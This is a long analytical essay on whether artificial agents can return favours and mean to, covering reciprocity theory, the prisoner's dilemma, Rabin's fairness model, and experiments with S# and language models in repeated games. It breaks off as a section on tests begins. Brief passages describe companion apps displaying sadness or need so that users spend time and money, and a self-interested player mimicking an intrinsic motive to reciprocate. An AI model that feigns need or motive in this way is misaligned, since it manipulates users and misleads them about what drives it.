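# Capacity for reciprocity and intention to reciprocate in artificial agents, and how people judge each

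## Being able to return a favour and meaning to return it

Reciprocity means returning benefit for benefit, or harm for harm, because of what the other party did. Sociologists have long held that it helps hold societies together, and economists study it with small games played for money. The topic now extends to artificial agents, including chatbots, companion apps, robots, and programs that bargain or trade on someone's behalf. Such an agent can reliably return cooperation without any motive to do so, and someone who sees only the exchange may be unable to tell it from an agent that has such a motive.

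The same gap exists between people. A man who cannot wash or feed himself for a week after an operation might get identical help from a paid nurse or an old friend. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) use the example of a paid nurse to distinguish "caring about" a person from "caring behaviour". Caring about someone is a stable disposition to meet that person's needs for the person's own sake. Caring behaviour is attending to those needs, with or without that disposition.

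Unlike the friend's help, the nurse's depends on wages. If the wages stop, the nurse will probably stop visiting, and continuing might even be improper. The distinction is not always this clear. Nurses come to care about some of their patients, and a friend may help partly in the hope of being looked after in turn. Earp and colleagues accept that it can be unclear, even between two people, whether one helps out of concern or in the hope of a return. An explicit contract usually settles the question.

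The paper argues that present AI systems are even less like a friend than a nurse is. A nurse might grow fond of the patient. A company can program a system to benefit its users and ask nothing back, but the system has no concern of its own for them, and it stays helpful only as long as its provider (the company or person that builds, runs or can change it) keeps it that way. This view relies on the assumption, which the paper states but does not try to prove, that current and near-future systems have no conscious experience. Someone who rejects that assumption would have to reconsider what such systems can care about, but the distinction between help and the motive for it would still stand.

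So far neither helper has had anything back. Suppose the man recovers and, a year later, drives his helper to hospital. To do that, he must have noticed the help, remembered who gave it, and had a car and a free morning. These make up his *capacity for reciprocity*, which is the ability to detect cooperation, remember it and act on it to return it. His *intention to reciprocate* is his motivation to return the benefit because the other party gave it. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "intention". If he drives her to hospital hoping for a place in her will, he intends to drive her but not to reciprocate.

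An agent intends to reciprocate only if the other's giving is its reason for giving back, and not just the event that triggered the response. A vending machine releases a drink because someone put in a coin, and a very simple program can cooperate because its partner did, in the same causal sense. Psychologists already distinguish ability from motive in people. Kassner, in *Willing and able to reciprocate*, hypothesised that people would be most likely to return a benefit when they had both the mental resources for effortful thought and the motivation to act for someone else's good.

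### Gouldner's norm

The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960) gave the classic account of why people feel bound to return favours. His essay "The Norm of Reciprocity", translated into Spanish as *La norma de reciprocidad*, distinguishes three things that earlier writers had often treated as one. The first is the actual exchange of benefits, in which what each side gives depends on what the other gives. The second is people's belief that those they help will generally help them in return. The third is a moral rule that they should, which requires at a minimum that people help those who have helped them and do not injure them.

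Gouldner suspected that every society has some version of this rule, just as every society has an incest taboo. He considered the obligation conditional, because people owe the duties of a role simply by occupying it but owe a debt of reciprocity only for what the other party has already done for them. He also allowed for delayed repayment. In the ceremonial gift exchange that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described, a return gift might take a year to arrive, and in the meantime the receiver had to stay at peace with the giver. Any agent that follows such a rule therefore needs to remember earlier encounters.

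Gouldner lists four things besides the size of the gift that affect how much the receiver owes: how badly the receiver needed the help, how much the giver could spare, what motives the receiver attributes to the giver, and how free the giver was to refuse. A week of nursing from a friend who used up her only holiday creates a larger debt than the same week from someone with nothing else to do. The debt shrinks if the receiver comes to believe that she was hoping for a loan. The receiver's own motive also matters, because it decides whether the repayment is more than a transaction. Gouldner quotes Seneca's similar view that a person who hurries to repay one gift with another is an unwilling debtor, and ungrateful.

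Gouldner gave two reasons why people repay help. The first is self-interest, since people who want help in future had better return the help they have already received. But self-interest is not enough where one side is much stronger, because the stronger side can take without giving. Gouldner therefore thought that people must also have internalised the rule, so that they feel obliged to repay even when they could get away with keeping the benefit. He warned against assuming that anyone who receives a benefit will be grateful for it, so whether reciprocity occurs in a given case has to be checked.

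Belmi and Pfeffer (2015), in *How "Organization" Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity*, tested the role of the giver's motives. They asked 325 people to imagine being treated to dinner by either a friend or acquaintance, or a friend or acquaintance from work. Felt obligation to return the favour averaged 4.89 on a seven-point scale in the private version and 4.45 in the work version. In a second study of 144 people, about a lift from the airport, the averages were 5.11 and 4.31. In both studies, people in the work version were also less inclined to attribute the favour to the giver's character, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in obligation.

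The result fits Gouldner's claim, with some reservations. The favours were imagined, and participants reported their sense of obligation and their view of the giver in the same questionnaire, so we can't tell which influenced the other. The airport favours also differed in substance, since the private lift went home and the business lift went to the office, which benefits an employer. The dinner study is better controlled, but the difference it found is under half a point.

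A third study by Belmi and Pfeffer bears on people's motives for repaying a favour. They told 182 people that the driver was either likely or unlikely to be able to do much for them in future. In the work setting, the prospect of later usefulness raised felt obligation from 4.44 to 5.03. In the private setting it did not. Obligation there was if anything higher towards the driver who was unlikely to be useful (5.50 against 4.97), though the difference was not statistically significant. Presumably the same people can think in either way, and the setting affects which way they do.

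Belmi and Pfeffer read Gouldner's list of influences as a "calculative" picture of reciprocity, hardly distinguishable from incentives, and contrast it with reciprocity as an ingrained moral rule. That reading seems hasty, because every item on the list concerns the favour already done. A person can consider how much the giver gave up, or whether the kindness was sincere, to judge how much they owe, with no thought of future gain.

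### Four combinations

Since capacity and intention can come apart, there are four cases to consider, and each has an artificial version.

An agent may be able to return cooperation and also intend to. No existing system is an agreed example, but a hypothetical one is a software assistant that shares a computing cluster with other teams' programs. It records which programs gave up processing time when it was scarce, and later gives up some of its own time because they did. It does this without an instruction to repay them and with no prospect of further favours. This description could make sense even if no one could build such an assistant.

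Much more familiar is the agent that can return cooperation but does not mean to. A shopping program that gives a discount to every customer who leaves a review detects a benefit, records it and repays it, and nobody supposes that the review moved it. The companion app Replika is a more painful example. Earp and colleagues recount how, after a system update, it stopped reciprocating its users' sexual advances, and some users said that the change did them real harm. What had looked like one party's response to another had depended all along on the provider's decisions. (The update arguably removed part of the capacity too, since a program that its provider has blocked from responding cannot act on what it detects. Much depends on whether one counts the provider's controls as part of the agent.)

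An agent can also mean to return a favour but be unable to. Suppose the imagined assistant on the computing cluster keeps its motives, but its provider wipes its records every night. It would still mean to return favours but would not know which programs had helped it. Or it might remember them but lack permission to release any processing time. People are often in this position too, and human societies allow for it. Earp and colleagues note that caring relationships secure the welfare of infants and frail old people, who may be unable to give anything back directly.

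A spam filter can neither return a favour nor intend to. It helps its user every day, but it works the same way for considerate and rude users and keeps no record of what they do for it, so its help is not a returned favour, even if users feel well served.

The second case causes most of the problems, because an agent that can return a favour but doesn't intend to can behave for long stretches exactly like one that does. Earp and colleagues cite the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who argues that a robot carrying out a command can appear to reciprocate, and that these "faux" acts then prompt the human to give something back.

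### Three games and three kinds of reciprocator

Researchers who study reciprocity mostly do so with a handful of games, whose rules are short.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both players get fewer points if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

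In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. The players have no earlier or later interaction, so a gift cannot be repayment.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so someone who turns down a stingy offer gives up money to return a harm.

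In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the players have nothing to reciprocate. When the game is repeated, each player can respond to what the other did before. Two players who always cooperate then average 3 points each per round, compared with 2.5 for two who take turns exploiting each other. The game also suits programs well, because another player can raise a program's score even if, as Earp and colleagues assume, the program has no welfare to improve.

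Three kinds of player can keep up that steady cooperation. A *scripted reciprocator* follows a fixed rule of returning whatever it received. The best-known rule is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A *self-interested reciprocator* returns cooperation only when doing so benefits it later. Examples are a program that works out which moves will earn it the most points over the remaining rounds, and the man who hopes to be left something in the will. A *motivated reciprocator* returns cooperation in response to the other's good will, even when doing so leaves it worse off overall. For example, it would take 3 points when it could have had 5, because its partner had treated it well.

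If any two of these agents play a long series of ordinary rounds together, both may cooperate in every one. An experimenter has to change the conditions to tell them apart, for instance by announcing a last round or by letting a partner help by accident.

Willingness to accept a loss is not enough to identify a motive. Belmi and Pfeffer quote a review of the experimental literature by Simon Gächter and Benedikt Herrmann, who concluded that many people are "strong reciprocators", ready to cooperate and to punish with no prospect of gain. This is evidence that those people are not purely self-interested. But tit for tat would also cooperate in a final round, even if that lowered its own payoff, because it copies the other player's last move. People also have motives that don't fit any of the three descriptions well. *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, 2020) reports an experiment with a dictator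 game played in both directions, in which players could also avoid the situation where they were expected to share. Analyses that ignored outside influences such as social pressure substantially overestimated fairness and altruism, so some of what looks like returned kindness comes from discomfort at being seen not to return it.

The three kinds can also mix within one design. Earp and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggested in 2022 that AI systems may need something like the motives behind human cooperation to handle complex social tasks as well as people do. He proposed dispositions towards fairness, tit-for-tat reciprocity and concern for reputation. On its own, a tit-for-tat disposition would produce a scripted reciprocator, and concern for reputation would produce a self-interested one if the agent cared only about the benefits of a good reputation. Fairness comes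 closest to the motivated kind, but even a scrupulously fair agent might treat everyone alike, and so give a partner who had been kind to it no more than it gave a stranger.

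## What an artificial agent needs in order to return cooperation

Scripted, self-interested and motivated reciprocators return cooperation for different reasons, but they need roughly the same abilities. Suppose a shop uses a program to order its stock, and a wholesaler's sales program sends one order early, at extra cost, because the shop has nearly run out. To return the favour, the ordering program must register the early delivery as a benefit, keep a record of it, and recognise the wholesaler when they deal again. The record must be able to affect what the program does. The program also needs a way to repay the favour, such as permission to pay the next bill early.

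### How each step can fail

If the wholesaler's program comes back under a new account name, the agent won't recognise it and won't return the favour. If a rival's program uses the old name, the rival receives the favour instead. Human shopkeepers can make this mistake too, but faces and voices make it rare, whereas anyone can copy or rename a program. An agent that can't tell its partners apart can still be generous to all of them, but it can't return a favour to the particular partner who did it.

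An artificial agent can easily register a benefit in a laboratory game, because the rules define which move is cooperation. In ordinary trade, a wholesaler's early delivery may reach the buyer's ordering program only as a changed date in a database. Unless the program compares that date with the promised one, it records a delivery but not a favour. It can also wrongly record a harm when a storm delays a lorry.

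The most familiar obstacle is a lack of memory. A chatbot that keeps nothing between sessions can respond to a user's patience within one conversation but not in a later one. A provider can fix this without changing the language model, the trained network that produces the chatbot's text, by storing notes about each user and adding them to the model's input. Similarly, researchers who test language models in repeated games often include the earlier rounds in every new prompt. How much an agent must remember depends on the exchange. To copy a partner's last move, it only has to store one item per partner, but to repay a gift after a year, it needs a lasting record.

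An agent may have a complete record and not use it. If the ordering program pays every supplier early, the wholesaler would have been paid early even if it hadn't helped. For the payment to return a favour, the program must be disposed to act differently when there has been no favour. A player that always cooperates in a game is therefore not reciprocating. Researchers can test for reciprocity by comparing how often a player cooperates after its partner has cooperated and after its partner has defected.

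A customer-service chatbot with no authority to issue refunds or discounts may have little to give a considerate customer except politeness. However, Earp and colleagues point out that an artificial agent's time and attention are much less scarce than a person's, and that its help may feel less meaningful for that reason.

### Tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments

An agent needs very little to play tit for tat, since after the first round it only copies the other player's last move. The strategy became famous through computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ran them against one another and ranked them by total score. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) recounts that tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It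 won again in a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the result of the first.

Tit for tat can never outscore the player it is facing, because it defects only after the other player has done so. It won on total score because many different opponents settled into long runs of mutual cooperation with it, while more aggressive programs lost points to one another.

Tit-for-tat works poorly when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating. They then alternate defections until another mistake breaks the pattern, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. More forgiving versions sometimes cooperate after a defection, which ends the cycle but also makes them easier to exploit.

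### When cooperating with tit for tat pays

Whether cooperating with a tit-for-tat player scores higher than defecting depends on how likely the two are to play again. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. As before, the payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

The tit-for-tat player's next move depends only on its opponent's last one, so at any moment it is about to either cooperate or defect. That leaves its opponent three plans worth comparing, with these expected totals:

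- Always cooperate: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- Always defect: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)
- Alternate, starting with a defection: 5 + 0 + 5*w*² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − *w*²)

Steady cooperation does at least as well as steady defection if 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2. Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating if 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5/(1 − *w*²). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w*² gives 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3.

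The chance of another round, *w*, must therefore be at least 2/3, so a series lasts at least three rounds on average. Comparing cooperation only with steady defection would give too low a minimum. At *w* = 0.6, cooperating throughout earns 7.5 points on average and defecting throughout earns 6.5, but alternating between the two earns about 7.8.

In a simpler version of the game, a player who cooperates loses *c* and the other player gains *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. Two cooperators each gain *b* − *c* per round, and two defectors gain nothing. Against tit for tat, always cooperating earns (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the chance of another round, while always defecting earns *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore earns more if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. The threshold is the same when always cooperating is compared with alternating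 between defecting and cooperating. If the giver of a favour loses 1 and the receiver gains 4, the chance of another round has to exceed only 1/4.

These conditions matter to a self-interested reciprocator. A tit-for-tat player cooperates with a cooperative partner whatever *w* is.

The calculation changes if both players know which round is the last. A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in that round, since nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure cooperation in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and could exchange messages. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The prompts hadn't told the models that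 play would stop by then, so this result doesn't contradict backward induction. The paper accepts that cooperation can be in a player's own interest when the end is unknown.

### A learning program that cooperates with people

Tit for tat is a fixed rule that suits one kind of game. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) wanted a program that could establish cooperation in many kinds of game, with both people and other programs. They first compared 25 existing algorithms. A generalised tit for tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games, and did particularly badly in long games because it did not adapt to its partner. Only S++, a learning program, performed near the top on every measure and at every game length.

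S++ chooses among ready-made strategies, which the paper calls "experts". Some aim at a particular division of the gains and punish a partner who departs from it. Others aim at a division but never punish, and one learns to predict the partner's moves. S++ estimates the highest payoff that each strategy could bring and discards those that fall below its *aspiration level*, a running estimate of the average payoff it can achieve. It follows one of the remaining strategies for *m* rounds and then updates the level:

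new level = λ^*m* × old level + (1 − λ^*m*) × average payoff in those *m* rounds

λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration level changes. If a greedy strategy keeps bringing in less than the aspiration level, S++ tries another strategy. When two copies of S++ played Chicken, a game in which each side gains by making the other back down, both began by trying to get the larger share and moved to fair strategies when that failed. Against some weaker programs, the greedy strategy succeeded and S++ kept taking the larger share. S++ is therefore a self-interested reciprocator by design, because it returns cooperation when cooperative strategies turn out to benefit it.

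Copies of S++ cooperated well with each other, but not with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and a human partner reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. (People did not cooperate consistently with each other in these games either.)

Crandall and colleagues then added "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new program, S#, picks messages from a fixed list to match the strategy it is following, and favours strategies that fit what its partner has just proposed. The team ran three studies of S# with 220 participants and 472 games in all. In the last study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. The follow-up *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes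 that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't communicate in words.

The messages let each side see what the other was offering, so a person could recognise a cooperative move as an offer instead of having to guess. They did not give S# any extra moves or anything more to give. An agent's capacity to return cooperation therefore depends partly on whether its partner can understand its behaviour.

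Pairs of S# programs did better than pairs of people, and Crandall and colleagues attribute this to human lapses. Many participants stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which nearly always left them worse off, and a sizable share broke promises they had made in their messages. S# rarely did either. The researchers estimated that human pairs could have done almost as well if people had kept cooperating and kept their promises.

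### Language models in repeated games

Language models have no built-in list of strategies for these games. They read the rules and the earlier rounds as text and write their next move. Because the text supplies recognition and memory from outside the model, the experiments mostly test whether a model's choice depends on what its partner did.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. Games ran for ten rounds, and a rational player who knew this would always defect. When GPT-4 played against a simple script that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, it never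 cooperated again after the first round.

Akata and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern by telling it beforehand that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate. It defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the opponent defected. GPT-4 could evidently adjust its moves to its partner's, but one sentence in the prompt changed how it did so.

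Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, reports more flexible play. Language models faced 240 established strategies in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's and did as well as the best of them, sometimes better. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, the models responded within a few rounds.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games, ten of which tested cooperation. Players could see the full history and, in most games, knew there would be ten rounds. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how often some models cooperated after each kind of move by their partner, with tit for tat added for comparison.

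| Player | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat, by definition | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three models clearly made their moves depend on their partner's. GPT-5 Nano hardly did, and LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more often with partners that had just defected. Affonso classes the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders" because they almost never cooperated after a defection. The figures don't support that label, because tit for tat never cooperates straight after a defection either. Telling the two apart would require checking whether a model cooperates again after a partner that defected returns to cooperating.

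The overall rates also call for some caution. Nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. The other sixteen, mostly cheaper models such as GPT-5 Nano, also played against each other, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from their partners. Uncooperative partners can't explain the lowest rates, though, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated after only about one in fifty of its partners' cooperative moves. The paper also gives a total of 51,906 trials, although by its own account the two designs yield about 57,900.

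Affonso also found that successive models from the same provider could behave very differently. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. If a business lets its provider upgrade the model behind its ordering program, the program may stop returning favours, although nobody intended the change.

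Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the effect of repetition most clearly in *CoopEval*, which compares single and repeated games. They explicitly told six models to maximise their own points. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so by the formula above the chance of another round has to exceed 1/2. They set this chance at 0.8 and showed each model the last three rounds.

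Average payoffs rose from 1.10 in a single game to 1.77 in the repeated one, on a scale where 1 means that everyone defects and 2 that everyone cooperates. Each cooperative move adds one point to a pair's total, so the models cooperated on about 10% of moves in the single game and 77% in the repeated one. The models and their goal were the same in both, so the increase when a partner could respond is strong evidence that they have the capacity to return cooperation. The increase is also what one would expect from agents that reciprocate out of self-interest.

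Much of the gain disappeared when partners changed every round. The models were poor at *indirect reciprocity*, which means helping someone because they have helped others. When the models had to rely on a record of how each new partner had treated others, the average payoff was only 1.41. Adding information about the partner's earlier partners lowered it slightly, to 1.36. Across the four games in the study, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

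*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often people and language models cooperate with a fixed partner and with shuffled partners. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner but in only 28.5% with shuffled partners. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). The largest fall in any model was Gemma's, from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with shuffled partners. Most of these models were therefore more cooperative than people, but their cooperation depended little on whether they would meet the same partner again, so it reflected generosity, or perhaps habit, rather than reciprocity.

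A longer memory does not necessarily help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number of earlier rounds that models could see, from none to 80, and concluded that longer recall reduces cooperation, though the size of the effect differed greatly between models and games. Llama-3.3-70B, answering without reasoning first, cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds at every length. Since it did so even with no history, its cooperation can't have depended on what its partner had done. The same model seldom cooperated with anyone in Affonso's games. Cooperation rates evidently depend on the prompt and setting as well as the model, so it would be rash to assume that a rate measured in one use will hold in another.

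### Whether an artificial agent can be given a benefit

When the ordering program pays the wholesaler early, the wholesaler's owners gain, but it is harder to tell whether the program itself gained anything from the early delivery.

Earp and colleagues define a benefit as anything that helps to fulfil a genuine need, and a need as anything necessary for at least a minimal level of well-being. They add that well-being usually involves subjective experience, which they assume current systems lack. On this account, these systems have no *welfare needs*, meaning needs whose satisfaction makes a being's own life go better, so nobody can benefit them.

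The paper allows that such systems have needs in a broader sense, called *goal-dependent needs*. A chatbot needs electricity and maintenance to keep running, and a program with a goal may need data or processing power to reach it. But a car needs oil in much the same way, and giving it oil isn't a kindness to the car. A program that pursues goals is more like an agent than a car is, because it may act to get what it lacks, but that doesn't show that getting it is good for the program.

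One objection comes from philosophers who hold that it is good for someone to get what they want, whatever they feel. If they are right, an artificial agent with real desires could benefit from extra data without having any experiences, and the dispute would then be about whether its goals amount to desires. Earp and colleagues leave it open whether one can benefit a person who is permanently unconscious. That case gives the objection limited support, since the person once had wishes and plans, and one might benefit them by respecting those.

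Most people seem to distinguish between a machine having a need and acting as if it had one. Von Schenk and colleagues describe a survey in which 299 people rated statements from 0 (definitely disagree) to 100 (definitely agree). Average agreement was 25.8 for the statement that machines need or desire money, 82.6 for the same statement about humans, and 64.6 for the statement that machines can be programmed to behave as if they desired money.

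An agent that acts as if it had needs can get people to help it. A user may spend an evening comforting a companion app that reports feeling sad, or pay for extra features to please it. Earp and colleagues argue that the real exchange here is between the user and the provider, which gains money, attention and data that it may sell or use for training. The app's display of need can hide this from the user. People also share more with a machine when they know that a human collects its earnings.

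An agent can return cooperation without having welfare needs. Tit for tat responds to moves and would make the same choices if its points were worth nothing to anyone. If the ordering program has no welfare needs, the favour it returns is one the wholesaler did for the shop's owner, much as an employee might repay a supplier on an employer's behalf.

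## What an intention to reciprocate adds, and how it could be detected

When the ordering program pays the wholesaler early, a researcher can't tell why from the payment alone. The program may have followed a rule, expected to gain later, or responded to the wholesaler's good will. To look for a motive, the researcher first has to know how it would change an agent's choices. The economist Matthew Rabin modeled this for people, and his model can describe any player of a two-player game.

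Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, started from the observations that people will give up something to help those who are kind to them or to hurt those who are unkind, and that they do less of both the more they have to give up. In the ultimatum game, for example, he expected most people to refuse ten cents out of a dollar but to accept a million dollars out of ten million.

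### Rabin's model of kindness

Suppose that Ann expects Ben to make a particular move. Her own move then decides how much Ben gets. Rabin takes the highest and lowest payoffs she could give him, ignoring wasteful outcomes (those where Ann could have made one of them better off and neither worse off), and calls the midpoint Ben's *equitable payoff*. Ann's kindness measures how far she departs from it:

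Ann's kindness = (Ben's payoff − Ben's equitable payoff) / (Ben's highest possible payoff − Ben's lowest possible payoff)

The lowest possible payoff in the second bracket does include wasteful outcomes. Kindness ranges from −1 to 1/2, and it is 0 if Ann's move makes no difference to Ben. Ann chooses the move that maximises her utility:

Ann's utility = Ann's payoff + Ben's kindness × (1 + Ann's kindness)

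When Ben is kind, Ann's utility rises with her own kindness, so she may accept a smaller payoff to treat him well. When he is unkind, her utility falls with her kindness, so she may accept a smaller payoff to hurt him. The 1 doesn't affect her choice, because her move can't change how kind Ben is being. Rabin included it so that bad treatment leaves Ann worse off even if she takes revenge.

"Ben's kindness" in the formula means how kind Ann believes Ben is being, which depends on what she thinks he expects her to do. Suppose they want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the opera and Ben prefers a boxing match. Ben goes to the boxing. If Ann thinks he expected to meet her there, he did what was best for both of them, and his kindness is 0. If she thinks he expected her to be at the opera, he gave up his evening to spoil hers, and his kindness is −1. Ben's move is the same in both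 cases, so payoffs that depend only on moves can't capture her different reactions.

Rabin calls a pair of moves a *fairness equilibrium* if each player's move maximises their own utility and both players have correct beliefs about each other's moves and expectations.

### A single round of the prisoner's dilemma

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, all multiplied by a positive number X. Ann and Ben play once and each expects the other to cooperate. If Ann cooperates, Ben gets 3X, and if she defects, he gets nothing. Neither outcome is wasteful, so his equitable payoff is 1.5X. Her kindness is therefore (3X − 1.5X)/3X = 1/2 if she cooperates and (0 − 1.5X)/3X = −1/2 if she defects. By the same calculation, Ben's cooperation has a kindness of 1/2. Ann's utility is:

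- If she cooperates: 3X + 1/2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3X + 3/4
- If she defects: 5X + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 5X + 1/4

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2X ≤ 1/2, so mutual cooperation is a fairness equilibrium when X is at most 1/4. At X = 0.2, Ann gets 1.35 from cooperating and 1.25 from defecting. At X = 1, she gets 3.75 from cooperating and 5.25 from defecting, so she does better by defecting.

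Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium however large X is. If Ben defects and expects Ann to defect, his kindness is −1/2, so she gets X − 1/4 from defecting and −3/4 from cooperating.

Unconditional altruism can't explain why someone would cooperate with cooperators but defect against defectors. By cooperating, Ann gives up 2X and Ben gains 3X if he cooperates, but she gives up only X and he gains 4X if he defects. An altruist who cooperates in the first case would therefore cooperate even more readily in the second. Someone who treats cooperators and defectors differently in this way, in a single round with no later interaction, must care how the other player is behaving.

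Rabin treats results such as the limit of 1/4 as qualitative. He did not fix the units of payoff, so the limit is not a sum of money. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) uses a related model that gives each player a *reciprocity sensitivity*, a non-negative number. Multiplying Rabin's kindness term by such a number, θ, changes the limit to X ≤ θ/4. A player with θ = 0 always defects in a single round, and a player with a higher θ resists a larger temptation.

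### Intrinsic and instrumental reciprocity

Ann's cooperation in that single round is *intrinsic* reciprocity, because she returns Ben's kindness for its own sake, as motivated reciprocators do. Self-interested reciprocators show *instrumental* reciprocity, which means they return a benefit to get something else, usually more cooperation. Tit for tat is neither intrinsic nor instrumental, although the person who chose the rule may have had either kind of reason.

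Over a long series of rounds, self-interest and an intrinsic motive to reciprocate lead to the same moves. A player without the intrinsic motive may even have good reason to imitate it. Duffy and Muñoz-García's *Cooperation and signaling with uncertain social preferences* shows a similar incentive in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where one player can't tell whether the other cares about fairness. In their equilibrium, a player who doesn't care about fairness cooperates at first to pass as one who does. The uncertain player then cooperates in every round, including the last, when the pretender defects. The fair-minded players in this model dislike unequal payoffs and don't respond to kindness itself, but a self-interested player could have the same reason to pose as someone with an intrinsic motive to reciprocate.

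### What "intention" could mean for a trained model

A programmer could write a program that calculates Rabin's formula and acts on the result. Whether it would intend to return Ben's kindness depends on what we mean by intention. The question is harder for a language model, because nobody wrote its responses line by line.

An intention to reciprocate could be a *stable disposition*. A model would have it if, across many settings, it gave more to partners who had meant to help it than to partners who hadn't, even when this left it with less. One sentence in the prompt changed how GPT-4 played repeated games, which counts against a stable disposition in that model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a more systematic check. It keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed, varies the player's persona, the wording of the instructions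 and the format of the remembered rounds, and runs each version 30 times.

The *trust game* gives a more direct view of intrinsic reciprocity. One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If they play only once, the receiver gains nothing by returning any. Affonso cites human averages of about half the money sent and about 37% of the tripled amount returned. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), three language models trusted their partners about as much as people do, but their repayments in one-off games bore little resemblance to people's. How the models' repayments compared with human ones varied with the game and with the persona in the prompt. A disposition that depends this much on an assigned persona is not very stable. (Money returned can also reflect plain generosity, so even a steady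 rate would need a comparison with gifts to someone who had sent nothing.)

In a more demanding sense, an intention is an *internal representation that guides action*. The model represents the partner's good will internally, and this representation causes it to return the favour. Researchers could compare the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output, on pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the partner meant to help. If they found a consistent difference, they could change those numbers and see whether the model stopped returning favours. They would need this step because a model might represent a favour as deliberate without that affecting its behaviour.

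A representation that guides action may still not be enough for an intention. The ordering program could have a database field for deliberate favours and a rule to pay early whenever someone ticks it. The field represents good will and affects what the program does, but only in one way, whereas a grateful person might offer a loan, a warning or an afternoon's work. The more kinds of action a representation can guide, the stronger the case for calling it an intention.

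An intention might also involve a *felt concern*, such as an experience of gratitude. Earp and colleagues assume that current systems have no conscious experience, which would rule this out for now. Tests of behaviour can't show whether an agent has such a concern, because two agents could make identical choices in every game while only one of them minded how others treated it. Similarly, Rabin points out that removing the 1 from his formula wouldn't change how players behave, although the 1 affects how badly off they are after unkind treatment.

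Being moved by someone's giving seems to require a stable disposition and something inside the agent that explains that disposition. It is less clear that it requires a feeling. A woman may repay an old kindness because she thinks she ought to, without feeling anything in particular about it, and most people would still say she meant to return it.

### Tests that separate identical records

Suppose three ordering programs have each received a hundred early deliveries from the same wholesaler and paid it early a hundred times. One program is scripted, one is self-interested and one is motivated.

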